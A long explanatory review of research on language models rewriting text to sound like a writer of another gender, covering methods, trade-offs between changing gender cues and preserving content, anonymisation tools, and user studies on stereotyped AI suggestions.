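Van Koevering and Field first tested whether the models were matching the style of each request by checking how well a property of the request predicted the same property of the reply. The strongest relationship, for the number of different words in job applications, explained 34% of the variation. For formality, the relationship never explained more than 8%.

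They then tested whether hedges and other features of the requests carried over into the replies and made them simpler. Some features did carry over. For example, GPT-4's emails averaged 1.5 hedges after a hedged request and 1.0 after a direct one. But this carryover accounted for only part of the difference in a few measures of complexity.

Copying is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but these tests don't rule out a large role for it. Most of the variation among replies comes from what each user wanted written, so phrasing could explain very little of it and still cause the entire gap between the two versions.

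The replies may also have differed in the text around the documents. One published reply to "Let's compose an email together" begins with an offer to help and an introduction before the draft. If the scores included such openings, a reply could seem less formal even if the email was just as formal.

The politeness results are better evidence that the models don't simply copy the style of the request. Politeness markers were 7 to 60 times as frequent in the hedged requests, but the replies were no more polite. The models apparently kept to a level of politeness typical for the document.

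### Phrasing and names inside a model

Van Koevering and Field also examined the small Llama model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer while processing a request. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the type of phrasing from these numbers. At the fifth layer, it was right 98.8% of the time. A probe trained to identify the gender of the sign-off name was most accurate at the same layer, but was right only 71.7% of the time.

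The probes don't establish the researchers' suggestion that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. Two kinds of information can be strongest in the same layer without being related, and the researchers conclude that the model keeps these two largely separate. A better test would be to train a probe on names and check whether it labels hedged requests as female. The gap in accuracy is also unsurprising, because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole request, which dilutes the effect of a single name.

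Another test replaced the activations for a hedged request with those for the matching direct request, one layer at a time. Replacing them in the early layers changed the model's next-word predictions the most. This is evidence that the phrasing affects the output, but the effect need not involve any representation of gender.

### How both tendencies can occur together

Flattening gender differences and responding to gender cues are compatible. A simple formula for the frequency of one kind of word shows why:

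output = a + b × input + c

Here a is the model's usual style, b is the share of the difference between inputs that remains after rewriting, and c is the effect of requesting a particular gender, which is zero when none is requested. Rewriting preserves the full difference if b is 1, makes every text come out the same if b is 0, and shrinks the difference without removing it if b is in between.

In the Congress speeches, GPT-3.5's rephrasing reduced the gap between women's and men's use of social words from 0.75 to 0.55 per 100 words, so b was about 0.7. In the email experiment, the two kinds of request differed by 5.7 hedges and GPT-4's replies by 0.5, so b was about 0.09. It was probably lower in the email experiment partly because GPT-4 was usually writing a new document instead of editing the user's text. The formula covers only one cue at a time, but hedges in a request also affected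 other features of the reply, such as word length.

Comparing a gendered rewrite with the original mixes the effect of the requested gender, c, with changes that rewriting makes anyway. In neutral rewrites, GPT-3.5 reduced women's use of social words from 8.26 to 6.69 per 100, a fall of 1.57, or about twice the original gender gap. If a request for a male writer also produced 6.69, a comparison with the original would suggest that the request caused the whole fall, although c would be zero. Subtracting the neutral rewrite of the same speech removes both a and b × input, leaving only c.

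Comparing rewrites shows the effect of the requested gender only if the instructions are otherwise worded alike. "Could we maybe make this sound like a woman wrote it?" is more hedged than "Make this sound like a man wrote it", and the hedging alone could make the first rewrite less formal.

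## Can the gender cues change while the subject matter stays?

Gender cues can change while the subject matter stays the same, but only slightly, and a classifier or a reader will often miss such small changes. Researchers have tried several remedies, but no published result yet shows rewrites that keep the facts and also clearly read as if someone of the requested gender wrote them.

### The trade-off

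Suppose a woman's review mentions a manicure, and a rewriter must make it read like a man's while keeping the manicure. In the made-up review data, manicures are ten times as common in women's reviews. At the rates Bamman and colleagues found on Twitter, a swear word is about 1.5 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman. A classifier that treats the cues as independent multiplies these ratios, so the rewriter needs about six swear words to bring the odds back to even, whereas changing "manicure" to "lunch" would remove the evidence in one edit.

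If training rewards a model when a classifier labels its rewrites as the target gender, the model will tend to change the subject matter. If it has to keep the subject matter, it will either fail to get that label or write a caricature of that gender.

Privacy tools face the same problem. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a trade-off between protecting the writer and preserving the text's meaning and expression. Its extreme example is a user who posts an email address so that strangers can write to them. No tool can anonymise that post without making it useless. Similarly, a review of a nail salon has to mention nails, even if that suggests the writer's gender.

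### Penalising changes of meaning

One remedy is to make changes of meaning costly during training. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, did this with the collection of 19,320 blogs that Argamon and colleagues had used to predict gender. Their rewriter minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = w₁ · [−log p(y | s̃)] + w₂ · [−log P(s | s̃)] + w₃ · [−log M_y(s̃)]

Here s is the original sentence, s̃ is the rewrite and y is the requested gender. The first loss falls when a gender classifier labels the rewrite as y. The classifier keeps training against the rewriter, as in Shen and colleagues' model. The second loss falls when a rewriter working in the opposite direction can recover the original from the rewrite. The third is meant to keep the grammar intact, and it falls when M_y, a language model trained on blogs by people of gender y, assigns the rewrite a high probability.

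Shetty and colleagues also tried a version of the second loss that measures the distance between vectors for the two sentences. The table gives their results for gender. F1 measures how well a separately trained classifier still identifies the real writer's gender, and guessing scores 0.50. Meteor measures word overlap with the original, counting synonyms as matches.

| Version | F1 for the real gender | Meteor |
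|---|---|---|
| Original blogs | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Plain copying model for the other gender | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Vector distance | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Restoring the original | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Restoring the original, plus language loss | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Two versions with different penalties fooled the classifier equally well, but one kept far more of the original wording. The copying model, which was not trained to fool a classifier, lost about as many words as the best version, so much of this loss probably came from compressing each sentence into one vector rather than from changing the gender.

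However, the restoration loss has the same weakness as Subramanian and colleagues' round trip, because it does not penalize swaps that the model can reverse. Most of the failures that Shetty and colleagues list are swaps of this kind, such as "mum" with "wife", "dad" with "husband" and "school" with "work". They come from a parallel experiment on age, in which the model rewrote adults' text as teenagers' and teenagers' text as adults'. One adult's "wife" became a "crush". In another rewrite, "i do believe all you need is love" became "i dont think all you need is love", which reverses the meaning. The paper has no sample rewrites for gender, and its human ratings cover only age.

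Shetty and colleagues see no obvious way to disguise the writer of such sentences without changing the words that carry the content. Their language loss may add to the problem, because a model trained only on men's blogs assigns higher probability to men's usual subjects as well as to correct grammar. Training M_y on everyone's blogs would remove the pressure towards those subjects.

### Keeping the circumstances fixed

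Hu and Li treat a rewrite as a counterfactual, meaning what the text would have been if the attribute had been different. For example, the input might be the sentence "Nice place, I got a haircut before work", labeled "male", with a request for a female writer's version. Their method produces the rewrite in three steps.

1. Abduction: an encoder infers the hidden circumstances, z, from the sentence and its label. Ideally z records a haircut, a satisfied customer and a visit before work.
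2. Action: the system changes the label to "female" and leaves z alone.
3. Prediction: a decoder writes a sentence from z and the new label, ideally something like "Cute place, I got a haircut before work".

To stop the circumstances from changing along with the label, Hu and Li encode each rewrite during training and penalise the model if the rewrite's z differs from the original's. For a small share of texts, they also have a label for a likely source of the unwanted correlation, such as the type of business, and they penalise the model if that label cannot be recovered from the rewrite. They also reward the model when a classifier finds the requested attribute in the rewrite.

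They tested rewriting only on sentiment, using a set of Yelp reviews deliberately skewed so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. Fewer than 2% of the training reviews were labeled by type of business. A model trained on them could wrongly learn to turn a complaint about a shop into praise for a restaurant. The bias score is the percentage of rewrites whose type of business matches the one that usually goes with the requested sentiment, so 50 means no link between business type and sentiment.

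With all its penalties, the model scored 61.4 on bias, compared with 67.8 without the two penalties that protect the circumstances. Its output also overlapped more with the original (a self-BLEU of 42.3 versus 36.3) and matched the requested sentiment slightly more often. Keeping the subject therefore need not weaken control of the attribute. But gender has few words of its own, whereas sentiment has many, such as "terrible" and "great", that work for any business.

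A related experiment supports the suspicion that classifiers push models towards stereotyped subjects. On the task of writing new reviews with a given sentiment, an ordinary language model scored 78.7 on bias. Hu and Li's model scored 89.2 with the classifier reward but without the two protective penalties, and the full model scored 59.8.

Their only test on gender also involved writing new text. The texts were short biographies, and the gender was that of the person described, not the writer. In the training data, each gender appeared with its own group of occupations 95% of the time. The full method lowered the bias score from 84.7 to 62.4.

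To use the method for a writer's gender, someone would have to decide which circumstances should stay the same and label some examples accordingly. Labeling the type of business might keep a barbershop from becoming a nail salon, but it wouldn't keep a steak from becoming a salad in the same restaurant, or a wife from becoming a husband.

### Editing only the marked words

Another approach leaves most of the sentence untouched. Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, train a gender classifier, then use LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision. Their program blanks out the words with the largest contributions, and a language model fills the blanks. The model chooses each replacement using the surrounding words and a vector that summarises the whole original sentence. Training pushes this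 vector to stay close to the original meaning while losing the gender cues.

One study compared several systems that rewrote women's Yelp sentences to read as if a man had written them. Its content score is the similarity between the vectors for the original sentence and the rewrite.

| System | Labelled "male" | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged originals | 17.8% | 100 |
| Shen and colleagues | 32.1% | 98.5 |
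| Masking, full system | 43.2% | 99.1 |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 68.8% | 95.5 |
| Masking, without the sentence vector | 84.2% | 96.6 |

The two masking rows show the trade-off within a single design. Without the vector that carries the original meaning, the share of sentences labelled "male" nearly doubled. The model did this mostly by putting "pistol" in place of words associated with women.

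Filling reviews with mentions of pistols lowered the content score by only about 2.5 points and barely changed the fluency score (a perplexity of 45.7 instead of 45.2). A content score of 99.1 is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite preserved the facts of the original.

The published samples from the full system confirm this. The system changed the boyfriend to a wife in "I had prosecco and my boyfriend ordered a beer". It also changed "worth the extra money to stay here" to "worth the damn money to eat here". Adding "damn" changes the tone, but replacing "stay" with "eat" changes the subject from a hotel to a restaurant. LIME finds the words that influence the classifier, including those for the partner and the place. Restricting edits to these words limits how many changes the model makes, but concentrates them on the content that most needs to be preserved.

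Tokpo and Calders had much more success rewriting sexist comments in neutral terms. In that task, 88.1% of outputs passed the classifier, with a content score of 99.7. In one comment, "the man learned his lesson" became "the driver learned his lesson", which can still refer to the same person. They describe changing the writer's gender as a harder and less distinct task, because it depends on the assumption that people's writing reveals their gender.

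### Hiding the gender instead of swapping it

A rewriter that only has to hide the writer's gender can remove cues without inventing new ones. The prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), adapted from one by Staab and colleagues, allows a model to generalise information but never to make it up. The model may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", or even to "I", but not to "my wife and I". The rewritten text is less specific than the original but introduces no false information.

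Some systems learn a neutral style from data. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Style Pooling*, trained a model to write sentences that are probable for every group of writers, which they call the intersection of the groups' styles. For a teenager's "it was so fricken hilarious", their model wrote "so utterly hilarious", while A4NT wrote "so boring hilarious". To discourage revealing words, they give each word a score based on its frequency f in each group:

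s = (max f − min f) / max f

Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this on age and race, not gender. For gender, the formula would suppress the subject more strongly than the style. In the made-up review data, "manicure" would score 0.90, while emoticons and abbreviations, at the Twitter rates, would score only 0.30. They acknowledge that the score can pick out content, although they found little harm to a classifier that later used the texts. They also warn that a "central" style can be that of the largest group.

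Ordinary translation needs no gender labels. Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, translated English texts into another language and back with a standard model. Unlike Prabhumoye and colleagues, they did not train a "male" or "female" decoder to translate back into English. They compared the results with systems trained to swap gender, including DLS, which borrows a method from machine translation, and Tag&Gen, which replaces words typical of one gender.

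| Method, on Yelp | F1 for the real gender | Word overlap (METEOR) | Content, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.9 | 100 | not rated |
| Translation through Japanese | 72.0 | 35.5 | 4.16 |
| Translation through Chinese | 72.9 | 34.4 | 4.19 |
| DLS | 50.4 | 34.6 | 3.42 |
| Tag&Gen | 33.6 | 36.3 | 2.89 |

All four systems have about the same word overlap, but human raters saw large differences in how well they kept the content. For "this hotel seems to be very poorly run", Tag&Gen produced "gorgeous run", while the version translated through Chinese read "This hotel looks terrible". The three raters were not independent, since they were volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory and some co-wrote the paper, but the gap is still wide.

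Translation kept the content better but hid the writer's gender much less. The classifier still identified gender well above chance, partly because phrases like "me and my husband" remain after translation into Chinese and back. Adelani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but it is an advantage for someone who wants the facts left unchanged.

Large language models can look for cues more selectively. In Staab and colleagues' system, one model guesses the writer's attributes and gives its reasons, and another edits the text to remove the clues. In a worked example on the writer's sex, the first round removed the direct references. The guessing model then relied on subtler wording, and after a second round it could no longer infer the sex with any certainty. In the main test, three rounds lowered the average accuracy of the guesses across all attributes, including age,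 location and sex, from 66.3% to 45.3%.

Planting false clues works better by this measure. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) had a model rewrite texts to suggest a wrong value, such as a low income for someone with a middle income. Across eight attributes, an attacker's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with 43.2% when they ran Staab and colleagues' method. A language model judging the rewrites scored those with false clues lower for usefulness (92.2 compared with 98.8) because it counted the clues as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants these inventions. That may be true of someone hiding from a profiler, but the inventions still make the text less faithful.

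The accuracy figures also make swapping look better than it is when the attribute has only two values. Frikha and colleagues report that removing clues prevented less than half of the leakage for sex. But if an attacker is right 90% of the time before the rewrite and 50% afterwards, the text now reveals nothing about the writer's sex, even though the relative fall in accuracy is only 44%. False clues brought accuracy for sex below 10%, so an attacker who suspected them could reverse every guess and usually be right.

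Asking a chat model to disguise who wrote a text gives uneven results. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) told GPT-4 and a small Llama 3.1 model to hide the writer's identity while keeping the meaning. Across 25 writers, a detector's average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.63 with GPT-4 and to 0.50 with Llama. With GPT-4, the score for one Yelp reviewer fell from 0.85 to 0.05, while another's stayed at 0.90. The experiment tested whether the models hid the writer's identity, not gender. Shokri and colleagues did not measure whether the meaning survived, but they suggest that Llama may have hidden identity better because it preserved less of the original.

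Removing gender cues may also fail to make a text sound neutral. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, even plain rephrasing shifted a classifier's errors towards "male".

### Telling a chat model to keep the facts

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to keep every person, place, event, opinion and topic, and to add no new ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether this prevents topic shifts when a model rewrites a text for a writer of another gender. Arora and colleagues told Llama 2 to keep the meaning, but some of its female versions still expressed more kindness than the originals.

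The closest recent test is by You and colleagues, who had two small models change the gender of the person described in a sentence without changing the meaning. Two raters judged 200 outputs and found that they kept the main idea in 98% and 93% of cases and conveyed the requested gender in 85% and 87%.

The researchers then switched off groups of model neurons they had linked to the other genders. The raters now found the requested gender in 99% and 94% of the outputs. One rater judged that every output kept the original meaning, but the other's figure fell from 93% to 86%. The second rater's scores show the usual trade-off between changing the gender cues and keeping the meaning. The disagreement shows how hard it is to define "the same meaning" once a gender changes.

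Newer and larger models would probably follow the instruction at least as well. But changing the writer's gender is harder than this task was, because no single word marks a restaurant review as written by a woman.

A prompt should also mention partners explicitly. In tests for *ProText* in April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote texts in a new style, for example to make them more humorous. Without being asked to change anyone's gender, the models sometimes assigned a gender to a text's author and changed some people's genders in ways that assumed couples were heterosexual.

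Separating the facts from the style may be more reliable than a general instruction. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a prompt that contains a bulleted summary of a student's post and several posts by other students. The model has to cover every point in the summary and take its style from the other posts. The prompt is meant to hide the student's identity, but a developer could adapt it to gender by supplying posts that women wrote about the same subject.

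A summary can still lose a hedge such as "fairly good", and a rule to cover every point does not stop the model from adding others, such as a husband mentioned in one of the sample posts. A second step could list every detail in the rewrite that is missing from the original and delete it.

### What remains when the subject stays fixed

Researchers could draw two conclusions from these results. The first is that a small gendered style exists, as Kang and colleagues' picture descriptions suggest, and that better tools could transfer it through edits such as changing "The main aim" to "My aim". On this view, the main problem is the training data and the scores that reward changes of subject.

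The other conclusion is that a switch between "male" and "female" cannot be free of stereotypes. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that most treat gender as binary and ignore its fluidity. Adding a third setting would not solve the problem, because any setting relies on an assumption about how a whole group writes and applies it to one person.

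To match the Twitter rates, a rewriter would add an emoticon or abbreviation to about one in every four 20-word posts. Over thousands of posts, this would reproduce a real average difference, so the first view is correct about large collections. But most posts would gain neither, so a setting that visibly changes every post exaggerates the difference. For single texts, the second view is more convincing.

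A user can avoid the problem by naming the change instead of the gender, for example "add an exclamation mark and say 'my' where you can". That request is clear for any writer, and it gives the model no reason to add stereotyped details such as a manicure.

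## Who is harmed, and who benefits?

Writers who want to hide their gender have the most to gain from gender-conditioned rewriting, though many only need to remove clues to their gender, not present as another gender. The best-documented problem is that rewriting models add false details to people's texts. Most other claims about benefits and harms are inferences, because researchers have mainly studied what the models write rather than the effects on users and readers.

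### Anonymity

Dabas, Madaan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text*, suggest that people could present themselves as another gender online to stay anonymous. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer*, mention whistleblowers and dissidents among those who might need to disguise their writing. If a rewrite invents a husband for the writer, that detail may help such people hide, but it could also discredit a whistleblower whose account has to be accurate.

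Staying anonymous doesn't require writing as a different gender. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes hiding authorship, which only has to make the writer harder to identify, from style transfer, which usually aims at a particular new style. In *I Am No One* (2026), a small Llama model profiles a writer's style from five samples and then paraphrases the text. This lowered an authorship detector's F1 score from 66 to 26. The score measures only how well the detector identifies the author, not whether the author's gender is still recognisable.

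Rewriting one group's text in another group's style can also leave a profiler as confident as before. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this on age, using Shetty and colleagues' system A4NT to rewrite teenagers' blog sentences as adults' and adults' as teenagers'. An age classifier's accuracy fell only from 64.7% to 61.3%, and the share of its predictions made with more than 75% confidence rose slightly, from 14.2% to 15.7%. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick's own system, which aims for a style common to both groups, lowered accuracy about as much at a medium setting (to 60.9%) but cut the share of confident predictions to 4.8%.

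### Fairer decisions

Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick hope that rewriting can also make decisions fairer, for example by hiding an applicant's age or gender from an employer. They trained a classifier to predict whether bloggers were students or worked in the arts, using data in which 95% of the students were teenagers and 95% of the arts workers were adults. The classifier relied on age, so it recognised teenage students much more often than adult ones. They then gave it rewritten texts. The table shows the gap between the two recognition rates for this skewed data and for data in which teenagers made up half of each occupation.

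| Text | Accuracy, skewed data | Gap, skewed data | Gap, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Age group swapped by A4NT | 59.4% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Common style | 74.8% | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Swapping the age group nearly halved the gap on the skewed data but removed about 60% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The common style reduced the gap further without lowering accuracy, so A4NT had probably deleted information about people's occupations. In support of this explanation, human judges who compared the two systems' versions of 188 sentences found the common-style version closer in meaning to the original 72% of the time.

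The common style was also unreliable, because at a milder skew of 80% it left the gap unchanged at 0.35 until the researchers used a stronger setting. The experiment was about age, but a gender rewriter that changes the subject of a job application could likewise remove the applicant's qualifications.

### Balanced training data

Another proposal is to rewrite a model's training texts. Dabas and colleagues describe their work as removing bias from data "at the source", and Mankarious and Zirikly rewrote men's posts because they had too few posts by women.

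Balancing a collection with rewritten posts can make a stereotype in it much stronger. Suppose a collection has 3,000 posts by men and 1,000 by women, and a developer adds 2,000 "female" rewrites of men's posts to even the numbers. At the made-up rates used earlier, 30 in every 1,000 posts by women mention a manicure, and 3 in every 1,000 by men. If a quarter of the rewrites mention one, the enlarged female set has 177 mentions per 1,000 posts, about six times the rate in the women's own posts.

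A rewriter that kept the subject of every post would lower the rate to 12 per 1,000. A model trained on this data would have less reason to link manicures with women, which may be what the developer wants. But the added posts would still describe men's lives. In a mental health collection, for example, they would be very unlikely to include depression after giving birth. Rewriting can balance the labels, but only more texts by women can add what women write about. Duplicating existing posts by women would not add anything new either, but at least it would not invent anything. (Dabas and colleagues duplicate sentences when they balance formal and informal text.)

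### Exposing bias in a collection of texts

In a footnote, Subramanian and colleagues say they hope models like theirs will become "powerful tools" for fairness researchers because they can uncover biases. The beard example shows how this might work. Nobody instructed the model to associate Vikings with men and mermaids with women, so it must have learned the association from its training text. A large chat model would be less informative about that text because it could have learned the same stereotype in earlier training.

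A rewriter is a poor measure of how strong a bias is, since it can turn a slight preference into a fixed rule. It can also make a bias look weaker than it is, because rewrites usually keep some of the original's subject. In Hu and Li's skewed reviews, the type of business matched the sentiment 90% of the time, but the two matched in only 67.8% of the rewrites from a model without their protective penalties.

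Counting words in men's and women's texts is simpler than using a rewriter, and it gives the actual rates at which each group uses them. A rewriter is more useful for suggesting what to count, since few researchers would think of comparing mentions of Vikings with mentions of mermaids.

### A user study with a built-in stereotype

Dabas and colleagues also wanted to stop a writer's gender from influencing readers. They trained a system to turn women's Yelp sentences into "male" and "formal" ones, then showed reviews to eight men and seven women. All 15 had studied the humanities and worked on raising awareness of gender bias.

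The researchers chose informal sentences because "mostly sentences written by females are informal". This was true of their data, but it was equally true of men's sentences. Their classifier gave women's test sentences an average informality score of 0.833 and men's 0.831. (They describe the reviews as formal in another passage.)

Most participants in the study by Dabas and colleagues said that the author's gender and way of writing strongly affected how they took a review. Of the 15 participants, 11 were satisfied with the rewrites, and about two thirds said they felt better after reading them than after reading the originals. Dabas and colleagues concluded that writers' gender needs masking. But they describe no comparison with men's reviews, and their questions drew attention to gender, so the answers don't show that the women's writing had biased anyone or that rewriting would help.

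The proposed remedy also relies on a stereotype, because it treats a formal, male style as the unbiased one. It also changed the content of the reviews. The system rewrote "this location is beautiful inside!" as "this place is very good" and turned praise for gorgeous surroundings into praise for the food.

### Which harms have researchers shown?

Researchers have documented many faults in the output of rewriters and related systems, but much less about their consequences.

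| Possible harm | What researchers have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| False details about individuals | Rewriters changed writers' spouses, meals and opinions | The changes embarrass writers or mislead customers |
| Stereotyped synthetic data and personas | Models gave white women "yoga" and white men "beer" when describing personas | Models trained on such text become more biased |
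| Impersonation | Instructions to write in a feminine or masculine style changed how people rated chat partners | Fraudsters use this to deceive people |

False details misrepresent the writer and can also harm readers and businesses. When Dabas and colleagues ran Prabhumoye and colleagues' method for comparison, it changed "the worst place" a woman had ever seen to "the best place", which would mislead anyone relying on her review.

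Subramanian and colleagues' model could also replace a writer's experience with something unrelated. When asked to make a writer aged 18 to 24 sound 65 or older, it turned a complaint about a cheating partner into "You cheated on America" and replaced loyalty with patriotism. The topic shifted as it did in the Mermaid sentence, although the attribute being changed here was age.

A tool that lets a dissident pass as a woman would also let a fraudster do so. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that propagandists could tailor fake text to a group by imitating how its members communicate. They cite a finding that bots posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, but this isn't evidence about style transfer, and the election came before most neural rewriters. Stereotypes might make fake text more convincing to outsiders but less convincing to the people it imitates, though this is speculation.

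The survey also raises a privacy concern, because these systems need large collections of text that may come with sensitive labels such as age and gender. For example, researchers guessed the gender of Yelp reviewers from their names.

### Do people adopt a model's stereotypes?

Stereotyped suggestions would do little harm if people corrected whatever a model got wrong. In two experiments on related questions, people wrote with an AI assistant.

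In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) analysed stories that 414 people wrote on their phones. Each person continued seven openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". As they wrote, 340 of them saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. For each story, the researchers told Llama 2, the model behind the suggestions, either to follow stereotypes or to go against them, for example by suggesting words that made the doctor a man or a woman.

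The table shows how many stories gave the character the stereotypical gender for every one that gave the opposite gender. It leaves out stories that never specified a gender. In the wedding stories, the stereotypical choice is a partner of the other sex.

| Story | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
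| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's wedding | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's wedding | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Counter-stereotypical suggestions moderately increased the number of female detectives (d = 0.59) and reduced the number of male presidents (d = 0.50), but stereotypical characters remained more common in every story. People also accepted words that would make a character male more readily than words that would make one female (d = 0.48 for detectives and 0.44 for presidents).

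Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference. This may be because people already wrote stereotyped stories without help, but the group without suggestions was also too small to show a modest effect. For example, the male-to-female ratios of 14.7 and 34.3 for presidents are consistent with only three female presidents in each condition (44 to 3 and 103 to 3).

People also accepted some parts of a suggestion and not others. When the model suggested a threatening female president, they wrote more female presidents than people without suggestions did, but made them benevolent (d = 0.41).

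Baumler and Daumé estimate that the model would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time for co-written stories to match the real share of women among American detectives, 26.3%. The estimate assumes a linear relationship between the two extremes they tested.

*Contaminated Collaboration* tested a stronger form of help. In a supervised room, 123 university students each read a biography of an imaginary graduate and wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for that person. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty students had no assistant, 41 could chat with a neutral version of Llama 3.3, and 42 could chat with a version instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, but they wrote the final plan themselves.

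The table shows the average share of agentic sentences, which present the graduate as independent or capable. It also shows how many essays recommended a career that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender.

| Assistant | Agentic, about men | Agentic, about women | Gap (d) | Stereotyped career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 0.66 | 45% |
| Neutral | 68% | 64% | 0.22 | 39% |
| Biased | 72% | 48% | 1.51 | 71% |

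The biased assistant clearly affected the essays, mainly those about women, but students did not fully adopt its bias. Compared with the neutral assistant, it lowered the agentic share in women's career plans by 16 percentage points when students wrote with it, and by 30 when the model wrote alone.

The researchers suggest that a neutral assistant may even reduce stereotyping, but the evidence is weak. People recommended stereotyped careers at statistically indistinguishable rates with a neutral assistant and with none. The gap in agentic language between essays about men and women was smaller with the neutral assistant, mostly because the essays about men were less agentic. The neutral group also recommended typically male careers to 60% of women and 62% of men, so its low rate of stereotyping partly reflects a tendency to recommend those careers to everyone.

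None of the students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. The researchers conclude that students can unknowingly "internalize" stereotypes, but the study measured the essays, not the students' beliefs afterwards. Some may have used the assistant's ideas just to finish the task.

*Contaminated Collaboration* also cites a 2023 experiment by Wambsganss and others on German peer reviews, in which students who used an AI assistant wrote texts that showed no gender bias. The assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the students had none to adopt.

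Both of the newer experiments used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and varied the gender of the person in the text rather than the writer's, so neither tested gender-conditioned rewriting. Someone who asks for a rewrite of their own review would probably notice an invented husband, but might not notice that the model had made a complaint more hesitant, just as the students did not notice the biased advice. When a developer rewrites thousands of other people's posts, there may be nobody to notice either change.

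### Remove, reverse or unsettle gender

Strengers, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Adhering, Steering, and Queering*, propose three ways for text-generating systems to treat gender. They illustrate each with invented job adverts, headlines and chatbot greetings, which they did not test on users.

Adhering means keeping to the usual practice of removing signs of gender. In its favour, Strengers and colleagues cite research suggesting that neutral job adverts make people of all genders more likely to feel welcome to apply. But sometimes the gender it removes is essential to the meaning. In their example, the headline "Men need to do more to help around the home, study finds", replacing "men" with "everyone" hides the finding that men do less housework. A rewriter could also hide the sexism that a woman is complaining about at work.

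Steering means emphasising gender in the opposite direction to the norm, such as by referring to nurses as men or wording a technology job advert to attract women. Unlike neutral wording, it tries to correct an imbalance. Baumler and Daumé's results give it some support, since counter-stereotypical suggestions led to more female characters. However, an advert in "feminine" language relies on a stereotype of what women like to read, and Strengers and colleagues accept that it may put men off. Steering could also create new errors in rewriting, since adding car parts to a woman's review to counter a stereotype is no more accurate than adding a manicure to fit one.

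Queering, a term from queer theory, means playfully unsettling the categories themselves. A job advert might ask for "cat, dog, or robot skills", and a chatbot might present itself as software to which gender doesn't apply. This leaves room for people who are neither men nor women, and avoids presenting the chatbot as human. But Strengers and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be nonsensical or distracting. Their queered version of the housework headline is about whether children should do all the housework, which draws attention away from the inequality between men and women.

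Steering and queering suit texts that don't report someone's own experience, such as adverts and chatbot greetings. For a personal message, removing clues at the writer's request is safer because it need not add anything false. Strengers and colleagues also want designers to disclose the assumptions behind their systems. A rewriting tool could apply this by showing the writer every change before anyone else reads the text.
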